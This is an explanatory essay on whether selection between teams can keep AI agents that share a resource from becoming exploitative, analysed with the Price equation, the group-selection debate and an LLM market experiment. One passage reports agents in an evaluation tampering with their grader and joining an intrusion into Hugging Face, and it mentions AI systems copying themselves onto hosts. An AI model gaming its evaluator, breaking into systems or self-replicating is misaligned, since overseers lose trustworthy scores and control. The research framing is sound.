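# Can selection between groups stop AI agents that share a resource from all becoming exploitative? An analysis with the Price equation

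## How a population of AI agents can evolve, and why groups might matter

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by calling tools and other software. Agents usually share these tools. For example, a company may run a hundred assistants that all use one search service, which can answer only a limited number of calls per minute. Other agents share a budget of money, a cluster of processors or an allowance of tokens (the word fragments that providers count to measure language model use). We call any such shared resource a *pool*.

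Suppose the search service can answer 1,000 calls a minute and each of the hundred assistants sends ten, so every call is answered. If the assistants send more than that, the service turns away calls at random, and the overload reduces its capacity by four calls for every ten over the limit. If one assistant starts sending twenty, it gets nearly twenty answers and the other ninety-nine get about 9.9 each, a loss probably too small for anyone to notice. But if all hundred send twenty, the service answers only 600 calls and each assistant gets six. One that then went back to sending ten would get three. An assistant therefore gets more answers by sending twenty whatever the others do, but when they all send twenty, each gets fewer than when they all sent ten.

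An agent is *restrained* if it takes no more than the pool can sustain, and *exploitative* if it takes more for itself at the expense of the others. These terms describe behaviour, not motive. For example, an assistant may flood the service only because its settings make it retry every failed call immediately.

Exploitation can spread through such a population even if nobody wants it to. Operators switch off the assistants that finish the least work and set up new ones by copying the settings of those that finish the most. The assistant that sends twenty calls finishes more work, so next month there are three copies of it. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes the same practice, in which people try different instructions for their agents, discontinue those that perform badly and copy those that perform well. An agent's *fitness* is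 the number of copies it leaves in the next period, counting itself if it survives.

If the hundred assistants are divided into ten teams of ten, each with its own limit of 100 calls, everyone in a team of restrained agents gets ten answers, and everyone in a team of exploitative agents gets six. In a team that is half and half, the exploitative members get almost eleven and the restrained ones a little over five. Restrained agents therefore do worse than exploitative ones inside every mixed team, but teams with more restrained agents get more answers per agent. If operators also compare whole teams and copy the better ones, selection between teams favors restraint while selection within teams favors exploitation. The Price equation, a piece of algebra from evolutionary biology, measures these two effects separately.

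### Three conditions for selection

Natural selection does not need genes. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, which amount to variation (individuals differ), heredity (successors resemble their predecessors) and differential propagation (some variants leave more successors than others). When a trait meets all three, it can become more or less common without anyone directing the change.

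The simplest thing for an agent to inherit is its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every task. Prompts vary because people, and increasingly other models, rewrite them. They are copied by pasting, so heredity can be close to perfect. A prompt spreads when operators paste it into new agents and drop its rivals. Pilgrim and colleagues ran populations in which agents inherited only the prompt, and two payment rules made those populations evolve in opposite directions.

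A configuration covers the other things an operator sets: which model the agent runs on, which tools it may use, how many calls it sends in parallel, and how long it waits after a refusal. The last two matter most for a pool. Operators tend to copy configurations whole, as templates, so a setting can spread because of the other settings copied with it. An aggressive retry rule that does nothing for an agent's work will still spread if it is in the same file as a well-chosen model.

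Models fit the evolutionary description most loosely. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, describe families of models that replicate through deployment and distillation (training a new model on the outputs of an older one), vary through training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention. Heredity here means only that new models resemble older ones. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this is enough, since even developers who train from scratch reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, are less sure, because developers borrow so freely from each other that lines of descent become unclear, and make such large design changes at once that selection explains less of the outcome. Their objection seems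 right for models, but it is much weaker for a prompt copied word for word into fifty agents.

Other processes can change agents' behaviour faster than selection does. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three processes: selection among fixed behaviours, selection plus learning that descendants inherit, and a process in which agents generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. When learning is effective enough, the third adapts fastest and plain selection slowest. An operator who notices the overload can likewise rewrite every retry rule in an afternoon. But faster adaptation helps only if variants are tested against the right target. In Lo and Zhao's model, if the target is misspecified, extra search converges sooner on the wrong behaviour. An agent that scored its own variants by tasks completed would presumably soon discover the tactic of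 sending twenty calls.

### Breeding or running wild

Researchers disagree about how far all this applies to AI outside the laboratory. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, started the current debate in 2023. He argues that competition leads companies and armies to adopt whichever agents get results, and that an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it. Agents under weaker constraints therefore, in his view, leave more copies, and careful developers cannot prevent this by themselves because less careful ones will build such agents anyway.

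Hendrycks's greatest fear was that AI agents would be selfish towards humans. He thought they might well cooperate with each other. He considered selection between groups and expected it to make agents kinder to their own group and more hostile to outsiders, including humans.

Boudry and Friederich replied that Lewontin's conditions are too easy to meet to support such a conclusion. Dog breeding meets all three, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Humans decide which AI systems to develop, release and discard, so AI is *domesticated*, and it would go *feral* only if systems began to copy themselves without supervision. They accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people have also bred fighting dogs. But they see no reason why selection by foresighted humans should favour selfishness by default,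 even in a competitive market. Airlines, for example, compete fiercely, yet flying has become safer because passengers care about safety.

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in *PNAS* on evolvable AI, meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. They worry about the breeder scenario too, because developers select for cognitive ability, which may erode control, whereas farmers selected for traits that left them in charge. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Szathmáry's institute, the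 HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, cites antibiotic resistance in bacteria as a precedent and argues that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for whatever escapes it.

When models and agent templates are in shared pools that anyone can download or copy from, users, hobbyists and competitors all shape fitness at once. Müller and his co-authors think this looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay he later condensed into a letter to *PNAS*, that many selectors are still breeders. Thousands of people who never coordinated produced medieval crops and most dog breeds, and their differing tastes made it less likely that everything would converge on one type. Müller and his co-authors had also offered the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code, as a step towards the ecosystem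 scenario. Boudry considers this breeding too, because humans chose the benchmarks that determine which of those agents reproduce.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appealed to the precautionary principle. They argued that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, and that tests of behaviour may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also pointed to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into host computers to do so, but granted that evolution had not produced this ability. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, was not persuaded and argued that breeders have judged by outward traits for millennia without knowing anything about the genetics.

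A case from 2026 complicates Boudry's position. Lo and Zhao's paper on coevolution cites an OpenAI evaluation in which roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 joined an intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face. Those agents were not reproducing on their own, so they were not feral in Boudry's sense. But a breeder controls selection only as far as the scores can be trusted. No one has fixed the point at which breeding turns into ecology, either. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to have a measurable threshold as part of an "evolvability risk assessment".

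For agents that share a pool, the dispute matters less than it might seem, because breeding is enough to make exploitation spread. Boudry and Friederich themselves allow that market competition can produce outcomes that none of the actors intended. Their airline example works because passengers who pick a safe carrier are safer themselves, but when an operator's assistant floods a shared service, the harm falls mostly on other people's calls. Exploitation therefore spreads as each operator selects for finished work, even though nobody selects for exploitation.

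In the 1990s, the geneticist William Muir found that breeding hens for egg production had very different results depending on whether he selected individual birds or whole cages. Selecting the best individual layers produced, within six generations, a strain so aggressive that many birds died from attacks by their cage mates. Selecting cages by their combined output produced calmer hens and more eggs. Humans controlled reproduction completely in both cases.

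### A short history of group selection

Darwin had the basic idea in 1871, when he wrote that a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards turned it into a general theory in 1962. His problem closely resembled the search-service problem, with food in place of calls. He argued that animals limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their food. He interpreted mass displays, such as the evening flights of starlings, as a kind of census that the birds used to adjust their numbers. In his theory, populations without such restraint would overexploit their food and die out, and restrained populations would take over their territory.

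Critics in the 1960s pointed out that restraint declines within a flock in every generation, because a starling that ignores the census raises more chicks than its restrained neighbours. Birds also breed much faster than flocks go extinct. In 1964 John Maynard Smith worked through an example with mice that live in separate haystacks and mix once a season. Any haystack with even one selfish founder ended up entirely selfish, and the unselfish type survived only under conditions he judged rare. George Williams added in 1966 that much of what looked like group adaptation was a by-product of individual adaptation. A herd of deer is fast because each deer gains from outrunning predators, so the herd's speed needs no separate explanation. W. D. Hamilton had already given biologists an alternative to group selection in 1964, when he showed that helping can evolve if the help goes to relatives, who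 tend to carry the same genes. By the end of the decade most biologists had given up on group selection.

George Price, an American chemist who had taught himself population genetics in London, developed the mathematics that reopened the subject. In 1970 he published an equation that expresses the effect of selection on a trait as the covariance between the trait and fitness, which measures how much the two vary together. In 1972 he extended it to populations inside populations, so that one formula covered selection among individuals and selection among the groups they form. Hamilton used the extended equation in 1975 to recast his own theory. He now argued that helping can evolve only if its benefits go to other carriers of the trait more often than they would by chance. This can happen through kinship or when individuals settle with others like themselves.

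Wynne-Edwards and his critics had argued over whether selection between groups was a real force in nature. With Price's equation, biologists could ask how large it is in a given population, compared with selection within groups. David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober revived the idea of group selection in 1994 as multilevel selection. In 2010, Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson argued that the kinship approach fell short, and 137 biologists signed a reply. Most biologists still prefer to reason in terms of kin.

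The old objection to group selection relied on groups dying and multiplying slowly. It may be weaker for teams of AI agents than for flocks of starlings, because an operator can close one team and duplicate another in minutes. But the operator can just as easily paste a successful prompt from one team into all the others, which removes the differences between teams that group selection depends on.

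### Restraint and diversity

The survival of restraint is one of two outcomes that are easy to confuse here. If each restrained agent has the trait value 1 and each exploitative agent has the value 0, the average trait value is the share of restrained agents, *p*. Restraint survives if *p* does not fall to zero.

The second is the survival of *strategic diversity*, meaning how evenly the population is spread over different strategies. With two types, we can measure it by 2*p*(1 − *p*), the chance that two agents drawn at random (with replacement) follow different strategies. It is 0.5 when the types are equally common, 0.18 when nine agents in ten are restrained, and zero when all agents are exploitative or all are restrained. Either extreme is a *monoculture*, a population in which nearly all agents follow one strategy.

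A restrained monoculture keeps the search service running, and many operators would be content with it, but it lacks useful variation. Hendrycks notes that variation limits cascading errors, because different agents tend not to fail together. Selection also depends on variation. In Lo and Zhao's comparison of evolutionary mechanisms, selection alone can take arbitrarily long to adapt a population to a changed environment if the behaviour it now needs was rare to begin with, and it cannot restore a behaviour that has disappeared. But diversity does not show that the pool is doing well. With fifty restrained assistants and fifty exploitative ones on the search service, diversity is at its maximum, but the service answers 800 calls a minute instead of 1,000.

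## How the Price equation splits selection in two

The Price equation compares a population with the copies it leaves. To apply it to AI agents, an operator needs to know each original agent's trait value, how many copies it left, and how much those copies differ from it. An example with two teams of ten agents shows how the equation works.

Team A has eight restrained agents and two exploitative ones, and Team B has the reverse. As with the search service, everyone in a team does better when more of its members are restrained, but the exploitative members do best. An exploitative agent leaves 1 + 2*p* copies, where *p* is the restrained share of its team, and a restrained agent leaves 0.3 fewer than an exploitative teammate. The numbers of copies can be fractions because they are averages over many pairs of teams like these.

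| | Team A | Team B | Both teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained agents at the start | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Copies per restrained agent | 2.3 | 1.1 | 2.06 |
| Copies per exploitative agent | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.64 |
| Restrained agents among the copies | 18.4 of 23.6 (78.0%) | 2.2 of 13.4 (16.4%) | 20.6 of 37 (55.7%) |

The share of restrained agents fell in both teams but rose from 50% to 55.7% in the whole population. If the operator doesn't have room for all 37 agents and closes 17 at random, the shares stay the same on average.

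### From a count to a covariance

Let *z* be an agent's trait value, *n* its fitness (the number of copies it leaves), and E the average over all the original agents. In the example, E(*z*) is 0.5 and E(*n*) is 1.85. An agent's *relative fitness*, *w*, is its fitness divided by E(*n*). A restrained agent has a relative fitness of 2.3/1.85, or about 1.24, in Team A and about 0.59 in Team B. E(*w*) is always 1.

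To find the average trait among the copies, we add up the trait values of all the copies and divide by the number of copies. If one agent's copies have an average trait of *z* + Δ*z*, they add *n*(*z* + Δ*z*) to the total. The average among all the copies is therefore E(*n*(*z* + Δ*z*)) divided by E(*n*), which is the same as E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)). Subtracting the original average gives the change:

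change in E(*z*) = E(*wz*) − E(*z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Since E(*w*) is 1, we can replace E(*z*) with E(*w*)E(*z*). The first two parts then become E(*wz*) − E(*w*)E(*z*), which is the definition of the covariance of *w* and *z*. The result is the Price equation:

change in E(*z*) = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) derives the equation in the same way and defines selection as the covariance. The covariance is positive when agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The other part, E(*w*Δ*z*), is the *transmission term*, which covers every change that comes from copies differing from their originals.

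In *Selection and Covariance*, Price (1970) presented his work as "a new mathematical treatment of selection in general". According to *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics* (Frank, 1995), Robertson and Li had independently found the covariance part a few years earlier, but it was only an approximation until Price added the transmission term.

The Price equation has two parts because the average trait can change in two ways: some agents' shares of the population change, or the trait changes in copying. Similarly, the average rent in a city can rise because more people live in expensive flats or because the flats themselves become more expensive. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, treats the equation as a version of the product rule from calculus, applied to finite steps.

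In the two teams every copy is exact, so the transmission term is zero and the covariance accounts for the whole change. The 20 agents left 20.6 restrained copies in total, so E(*nz*) is 20.6 / 20 = 1.03. The covariance is therefore 1.03 − 1.85 × 0.5 = 0.105. Dividing it by 1.85 gives 0.057, which is the observed rise of 5.7 percentage points.

Copying is not always this faithful. Suppose someone edits the prompts during copying, and 5% of the restrained agents' copies are exploitative. The transmission term is then −0.028, which cancels about half the gain from selection. If a little over 10% were exploitative, restraint would not become more common.

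The equation applies to any kind of copying, provided that each descendant can be traced to an ancestor. In a simulation of resource use, *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) counts an agent that imitates another as the other's descendant. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* applies the equation to songs and treats the people who influenced a singer as the singer's ancestors. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, studies AI systems that design their own successors, and defines fitness as the computing resources that humans allocate to a program's descendants. The equation also applies when an operator pastes prompts from one agent to another.

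### Splitting the covariance by team

So far the equation has ignored the teams. To bring them in, let *W* be the average relative fitness in a team and *Z* its average trait value. By the definition of covariance, the average of *wz* inside any one team equals the covariance of *w* and *z* among its members plus *WZ*. Averaging this over all the teams gives

E(*wz*) = E(covariance within a team) + E(*WZ*)

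The average of the team averages is the population average, so E(*w*)E(*z*) equals E(*W*)E(*Z*). Subtracting it from both sides gives

Cov(*w*, *z*) = Cov(*W*, *Z*) + E(covariance within a team)

Statisticians call this the law of total covariance. The *between-group term*, Cov(*W*, *Z*), is positive when teams with more restrained agents leave more copies per agent. The *within-group term*, the average of the covariances inside the teams, is negative when exploitative agents leave more copies than their restrained teammates.

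For the example, it is easier to calculate both terms in copies per agent and divide by the population's mean fitness at the end. Team A leaves 2.36 copies per agent, which is 0.51 above the population mean of 1.85, and its restrained share is 0.3 above the population's, so the product of the two differences is 0.153. Team B is below both population values by the same amounts, so its product is also 0.153. The between-group term is the average of the two products, +0.153.

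Inside a team, the covariance is *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference in fitness between restrained and exploitative agents. In Team A this is 0.8 × 0.2 × −0.3, or −0.048. Team B has the same two shares reversed, so its covariance is the same, and the within-group term is −0.048. The between-group and within-group terms add up to 0.105, as before. Dividing each term by 1.85 shows that selection between the teams raised the share of restrained agents by 8.3 percentage points and selection within them lowered it by 2.6.

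The split is exact only if the operator weights each team by its number of agents at the start. Suppose Team B had 30 agents in the same proportions, six restrained and 24 exploitative. The restrained share of the population would then rise from 35% to 39.2%, a gain of 4.2 points. If the operator gave the two teams equal weight, the calculation would still show a gain of 5.7 points, because it would treat Team B's 30 agents as if they were ten.

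Fitness must also be scaled by the mean of the whole population. If an operator instead scored each agent against its own team's average, which seems fairer to agents in weak teams, every team would have an average score of exactly 1 and the between-group term would be zero. In the example, the operator would see only the losses inside the teams, 2.0 points in Team A and 3.6 in Team B, and would conclude that restraint was declining.

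The within-group term is the average of those two losses, weighted by the number of copies each team left. It is 2.6 points, lower than the plain average of 2.8, because Team A had the smaller loss and left more copies.

Price derived the split differently in 1972. As Frank (2012) explains in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, we can apply the original equation to whole teams, treating each team as an individual. The covariance is then the between-group term, and the transmission term contains the change in each team's average. That average changes because of selection among the team's members, so we can apply the equation again inside each team, and again inside any smaller teams it contains. Shelton (2013) points out in *An Introduction to the Price Equation* that selection at a lower level can therefore look like faulty copying at a higher one. An operator who records only team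 averages would see that Team A's successor is slightly less restrained than the original, and might look for an error in the copied prompts when the cause was selection within the team.

### Simpson's paradox

Simpson's paradox occurs when a trend appears in every group but reverses once the groups are combined. *Cooperation in microbial communities and their biotechnological applications* illustrates it with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In the early 1970s, the university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, which led to an accusation of discrimination. The figures for individual departments showed no such bias. Women had applied more often to the most competitive departments, which rejected most applicants of either sex.

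The two teams resemble those departments. In each team, an exploitative agent leaves 0.3 more copies than a restrained one. But eight of the ten restrained agents are in Team A, and eight of the ten exploitative agents are in Team B, where both types leave fewer copies than in Team A. Across the population, restrained agents therefore average 2.06 copies and exploitative agents 1.64. Team A's share of all agents grows from 50% to 64%, and because most of its members are restrained, the share of restrained agents in the population also grows.

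The combined figures at Berkeley were misleading because the question was whether departments treated men and women differently. For the agents, an operator can use the combined figures to see whether restraint is spreading, and the figures for each team to see which agents are gaining relative to their teammates.

Biologists had trouble with the same distinction. Prosocial World (2022) argues that W. D. Hamilton overlooked group selection in his original theory of helping because he calculated only what would evolve in the whole population. He did not separately calculate what does best locally, so he had no discrepancy between the two results to explain.

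Whether the reversal happens depends on how unevenly the two types are spread over the teams, which biologists call assortment, and on how much more a restrained team produces.

### One step at a time

The Price equation is an identity, meaning that both sides contain the same information, arranged differently. It therefore always holds for a step that has already happened, provided that the counts are right. But as Frank explains, it gives the new average of the trait and not the new covariance, which we need to calculate the next step.

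In the example, the restrained share after one step is 55.7%. If both teams stay together and the rule for fitness does not change, the share rises again, to 60.9%. If the operator instead reshuffles all the agents into new teams with equal restrained shares, it falls to 51.9%, because there is no longer any difference between teams for selection to act on. The Price equation fits both outcomes exactly, but the record of the first step does not show which one will follow. To forecast, we need to know how fitness depends on an agent's own behaviour and on its teammates, and how the operator forms new teams.

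Biologists call this limitation a lack of *dynamic sufficiency*. Frank objects to treating it as a defect of the equation, because no method can forecast without the assumptions of an ordinary population model, and given those assumptions the Price equation can forecast as far ahead as the model can.

Harris adds the assumptions that every program has a fixed fitness and leaves exact copies. The Price equation then implies that the population's average fitness can never fall. If programs can instead design successors that differ from themselves, average fitness can fall, even towards zero. Agents that share a pool break the assumption of fixed fitness, because their fitness depends on their teammates. In the reshuffled teams, every copy is exact, yet average fitness falls from 1.95 copies to 1.88 as exploitative agents spread.

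The equation also has no term for the shared pool. Gardner notes that it omits competition for resources, which many biologists regard as essential to natural selection. Lineages that grow without limit still undergo selection if they grow at different rates. A shortage of compute or a new rate limit therefore affects the equation only by changing how many copies each agent leaves.

### Is the equation empty?

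Some critics think these limits make the equation worthless. The economist Matthijs van Veelen and his colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent, which is always true but doesn't help a team win. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield made a similar complaint in a 2011 book, calling the equation a mirage that can fool people into thinking they have built a model.

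Gardner replies that the value of Cruyff's remark depends on who hears it. A child learning football who asks how to win needs to know this, because winning means scoring more goals. He thinks the Price equation likewise defines selection, and does so for every case, which no model built on particular assumptions can do. He does not claim that it predicts anything.

Gardner's main evidence is the long argument between supporters of kin selection and group selection. He holds that the two sides were dividing the same covariance in different ways. In the example of the two teams, a restrained agent is on average in a team that is 68% restrained, and an exploitative agent in one that is 32% restrained. Fitness rises by two copies as *p* goes from 0 to 1, so this 36-point difference gives each restrained agent 0.72 more copies, while holding back loses it 0.3. The net advantage is 0.42 copies.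 Multiplying this by 0.25, the variance of the trait, gives 0.105, the same total as the between-group and within-group terms. This is the kin-selection calculation, with similarity between teammates in place of family ties.

The critics dispute that this equivalence is general. Van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012) tested it on a simple model in *Group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent* and found that it failed. They concluded that the Price equation had led biologists to a false result, and that such results are usually correct only under extra assumptions.

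Part of this dispute is about emphasis. Frank had called the equation a "mathematical tautology" in 1995, and had said that it could solve no problem that other methods could not. He later complained that van Veelen and his colleagues had presented much the same point as a correction of his work. He defends the equation as a useful notation that makes some connections easier to see, but is the wrong tool for many problems.

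Van Veelen has since made the objection more precise. *The problem with the price equation* (2020) accepts that the terms have a clear meaning in simple linear models, but denies that they have one in general. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025) then showed that there are many Price-like equations, one for each statistical model of how the trait affects fitness, and that all of them are always true. In one of van Veelen's artificial populations, fitness rose with the square of the trait and had no linear component. The equation based on a straight line still held exactly, but it gave a linear effect of 0.984 where the true value was zero. The equation that allowed for a squared effect came close to the true values of both the linear and squared effects. Van Veelen therefore proposes checking whether the quantities that a model treats as constants stay the same when the make-up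 of the population changes, as they should if the model is right.

The example fails this check if we treat its overall figures as the effect of restraint. In the original teams, restrained agents leave 0.42 more copies than exploitative ones. After the reshuffle they leave 0.3 fewer, and only the numbers in the fitness rule stay the same. An exploitative agent that became restrained would leave 0.1 fewer copies, not 0.42 more. It would lose 0.3 copies by switching and gain back 0.2 because its team's restrained share would rise by a tenth.

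Gardner's defence therefore holds when the equation is used to measure a step that has already happened, but van Veelen's objection applies if someone uses the result to explain or predict. Even for a past step, biologists disagree about whether the between-group term measures an effect of the group itself, and some prefer to split selection using contextual analysis instead.

The objection matters more for real pools than for the two teams, because the teams' fitness rule is linear. The fitness rule for the search service that turns away excess calls is nonlinear. In a team of ten with one exploitative assistant, that assistant gets almost nine more answers than each restrained teammate. With nine exploitative assistants, each gets a little over three more than the restrained teammate. An operator who measured the disadvantage of restraint one month could not assume it would be the same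 the next if the mix of assistants had changed.

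## What selection does when there are no groups

If all the agents form a single group, the group's average is also the population's average, so the between-group term is zero. With exact copying, only the within-group term is left. Let *r* be the number of copies that a restrained agent leaves and *x* the number that an exploitative agent leaves. The share of restrained agents, *p*, then changes in each step by

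change in *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*r* − *x*) / E(*n*)

where E(*n*) is again the average number of copies. Dividing by E(*n*) affects only how fast the share changes. If we leave it out and let copying go on continuously, we get the *replicator equation*, the standard model of selection in a large population without groups:

d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*r* − *x*)

Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, give the replicator equation for any number of strategies. A strategy's share grows if its fitness is above the population average and shrinks if it is below. The equation also describes imitation if individuals switch to a better strategy with a probability proportional to the expected gain. It can therefore cover both operators who copy a more successful rival's prompt and operators who set up new agents.

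*The Price equation program* (2018) also derives the two-type case from the Price equation. According to *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019), the replicator equation is usually easier to read when fitness depends on the mix of types. Like the Price equation, though, it needs fitness values as inputs.

### Why exploitation takes over

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is positive as long as both types exist, so the direction of change depends only on which type leaves more copies. Suppose an exploitative agent always leaves *s* more copies than a restrained one. Then d*p*/d*t* = −*sp*(1 − *p*), and the odds of drawing a restrained agent, *p*/(1 − *p*), shrink exponentially:

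odds at time *t* = starting odds × e^(−*st*)

The share of restrained agents falls fastest when the two types are equally common and slowly when either is rare, because selection then has little variation to act on. It keeps falling rather than settling at a mixture. In the equation it approaches zero without reaching it, but in a real population the operator eventually shuts down the last restrained agent. The exploitative type has then reached *fixation*, meaning that it makes up the whole population.

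The search service turns away the same fraction of everyone's calls, so an exploitative assistant, which sends twenty, always gets twice as many answers as a restrained one, which sends ten. If assistants leave copies in proportion to their answers, the ratio of restrained to exploitative assistants halves every month. If one assistant in a hundred is exploitative at the start, the restrained ones are in the minority after seven months, and we would expect fewer than one to be left after fourteen. Meanwhile, the average number of answers per assistant falls from almost ten to six.

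The damage to the service does not slow this down, because it affects both types in the same proportion and cancels out of the comparison. The same happens if we put the twenty agents from the two-team example into one team, because they all gain equally from one another's restraint. The restrained share falls from 50% to 45.9% in the first step, whereas with separate teams it rose to 55.7%. After ten steps it is 11%, and the average agent leaves 1.19 copies instead of 1.85.

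In a population without structure, cooperation always dies out if exploiters do better than cooperators at every mix of the two types, which Traulsen and Hauert call *dominance*. They also describe *bistability*, where either type wins if it starts out common enough, and *coexistence*, where each type does better when it is rare and the two settle at a stable mixture. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review of the field, treats the extinction of cooperation as the only outcome in populations without structure, which is too strong as a general rule.

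A fee per call can let restrained assistants coexist with exploitative ones instead of being replaced by them. Suppose each call to the search service costs an assistant 0.4 times the value it gets from an answer. Sending twenty calls then pays better than sending ten only while the service answers more than 40% of calls. The rate falls to exactly 40% when 75 of the hundred assistants are exploitative, so selection would stop there, with 25 restrained assistants left. But the assistants would be paying for 1,750 calls to get 700 answers. The fees would equal the whole value of the answers, so the assistants would gain nothing overall from the service. The economist H. Scott Gordon described a similar outcome for open fisheries in 1954.

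Chance also matters when there are few agents. Traulsen and Hauert give a formula for the probability that a single newcomer's type takes over, in a model where one agent at a time leaves a copy that replaces a randomly chosen agent. If exploitative agents are twice as fit, a lone exploitative agent among nineteen restrained ones takes over about half the time, while a lone restrained agent among nineteen exploitative ones does so about once in a million times. If the types are equally fit, a lone agent of either type has a one in twenty chance. Once all the agents are exploitative, restraint can come back only if someone rewrites a prompt or brings in a new agent.

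### Twenty agents in a market

Pilgrim and colleagues tested what selection does to language-model agents in a single population. Each run had twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that differed only in their system prompts. In every round the agents got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The researchers turned off the model's extended thinking, so an agent could work through a problem only by writing out the steps in its reply.

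Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents also paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer, and tokens were free. In the other, they paid one unit for each token they wrote, with no fine for wrong answers. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor Claude had access to the payment rule, and the agents had no feedback or memory.

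To stay solvent, an agent had to get at least 80% of its answers right in the first market, or write no more than 100 tokens per answer in the second. At the start, the average agent was far from meeting either requirement and lost a little over 200 units a round in both markets.

The researchers ran each market ten times, for 25 rounds each time. They also ran ten populations under a neutral condition with no payments or bankruptcies. In this condition, they removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents.

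| Average over ten runs | Fine for wrong answers | Charge per token | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's share of the final agents | 47% | 93% | 32% |

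Prompts in the first market accordingly came to include instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", and those in the second included "You are a silent calculator".

Each run began with twenty founders, so the number of founding lineages left shows how much the population narrowed. In the neutral condition, chance alone removed about two-thirds of the lineages. The token market replaced agents at almost exactly the same rate, yet in eight of its ten runs every final agent descended from one founder, which never happened in the neutral runs. The difference therefore comes from which agents were copied, not from how many were replaced. Agents descended from the same founder could still differ, because Claude rewrote the prompt each time an agent was copied.

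### Selection on a trait nobody priced

The token market did not penalize mistakes, yet accuracy collapsed because accuracy and token use are *correlated traits*, meaning that agents with more of one tend to have more of the other. Models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps, which takes tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation was 0.82, and it was almost as strong in the neutral condition, so selection had not created it.

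The Price equation shows how the effect carries over. Suppose an agent's relative fitness depends only on its token use, and falls by an amount *b* for each extra token. The covariance of fitness and accuracy is then

Cov(fitness, accuracy) = −*b* × Cov(tokens, accuracy)

Agents that write more are more accurate, so the right-hand side is negative and accuracy falls, even though no payment depends on accuracy. Accuracy would stay the same only if it were unrelated to token use.

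The same could happen with restraint. An operator who selects for accuracy without considering token use may end up with agents that use more of a shared token budget. In the market with fines for mistakes, token use rose by 42%. But this is weak evidence, because token use also rose in the neutral condition, and the final difference between the two was not statistically significant. The other three changes in the markets differed significantly from the neutral condition.

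### Separating selection from rewriting

The neutral condition was necessary because a population can change without selection. If Claude tends to make prompts longer and more careful when it rewrites them, accuracy will rise even if every agent has the same chance of leaving copies. Pilgrim and colleagues call this mutation bias, and it belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. Choosing at random which agents are copied and which are removed makes the covariance of fitness and accuracy zero on average, so the change in accuracy in the neutral condition is an estimate of the transmission term.

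In the neutral runs, accuracy rose by 29 points. With only ten runs, this was not statistically significant, but the researchers could not rule out some bias towards elaborate prompts. Any such bias would have helped selection in the market that fined mistakes and worked against it in the token market. Measured against the neutral result, selection would account for only 27 of the 57 points gained in the first market, and would have lowered accuracy in the token market by 57 points instead of 27.

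These figures are rough. The market that fined mistakes replaced far fewer agents than the neutral condition, so Claude rewrote fewer prompts there and any bias had less chance to build up. Selection therefore probably accounts for more than 27 points of that gain. The bias may also depend on the prompt, because rewrites of "Silence is mandatory" may not drift in the same direction as rewrites of an ordinary prompt. Every new prompt had a known parent, so one could instead calculate the two terms directly for each round.

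Without such a control, a change in behaviour over generations is hard to interpret. Pilgrim and colleagues mention a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over ten generations. The most successful half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers, who then wrote their own strategies. Selection may have caused the increase, but so may a tendency of the model to write more cooperative strategies each time.

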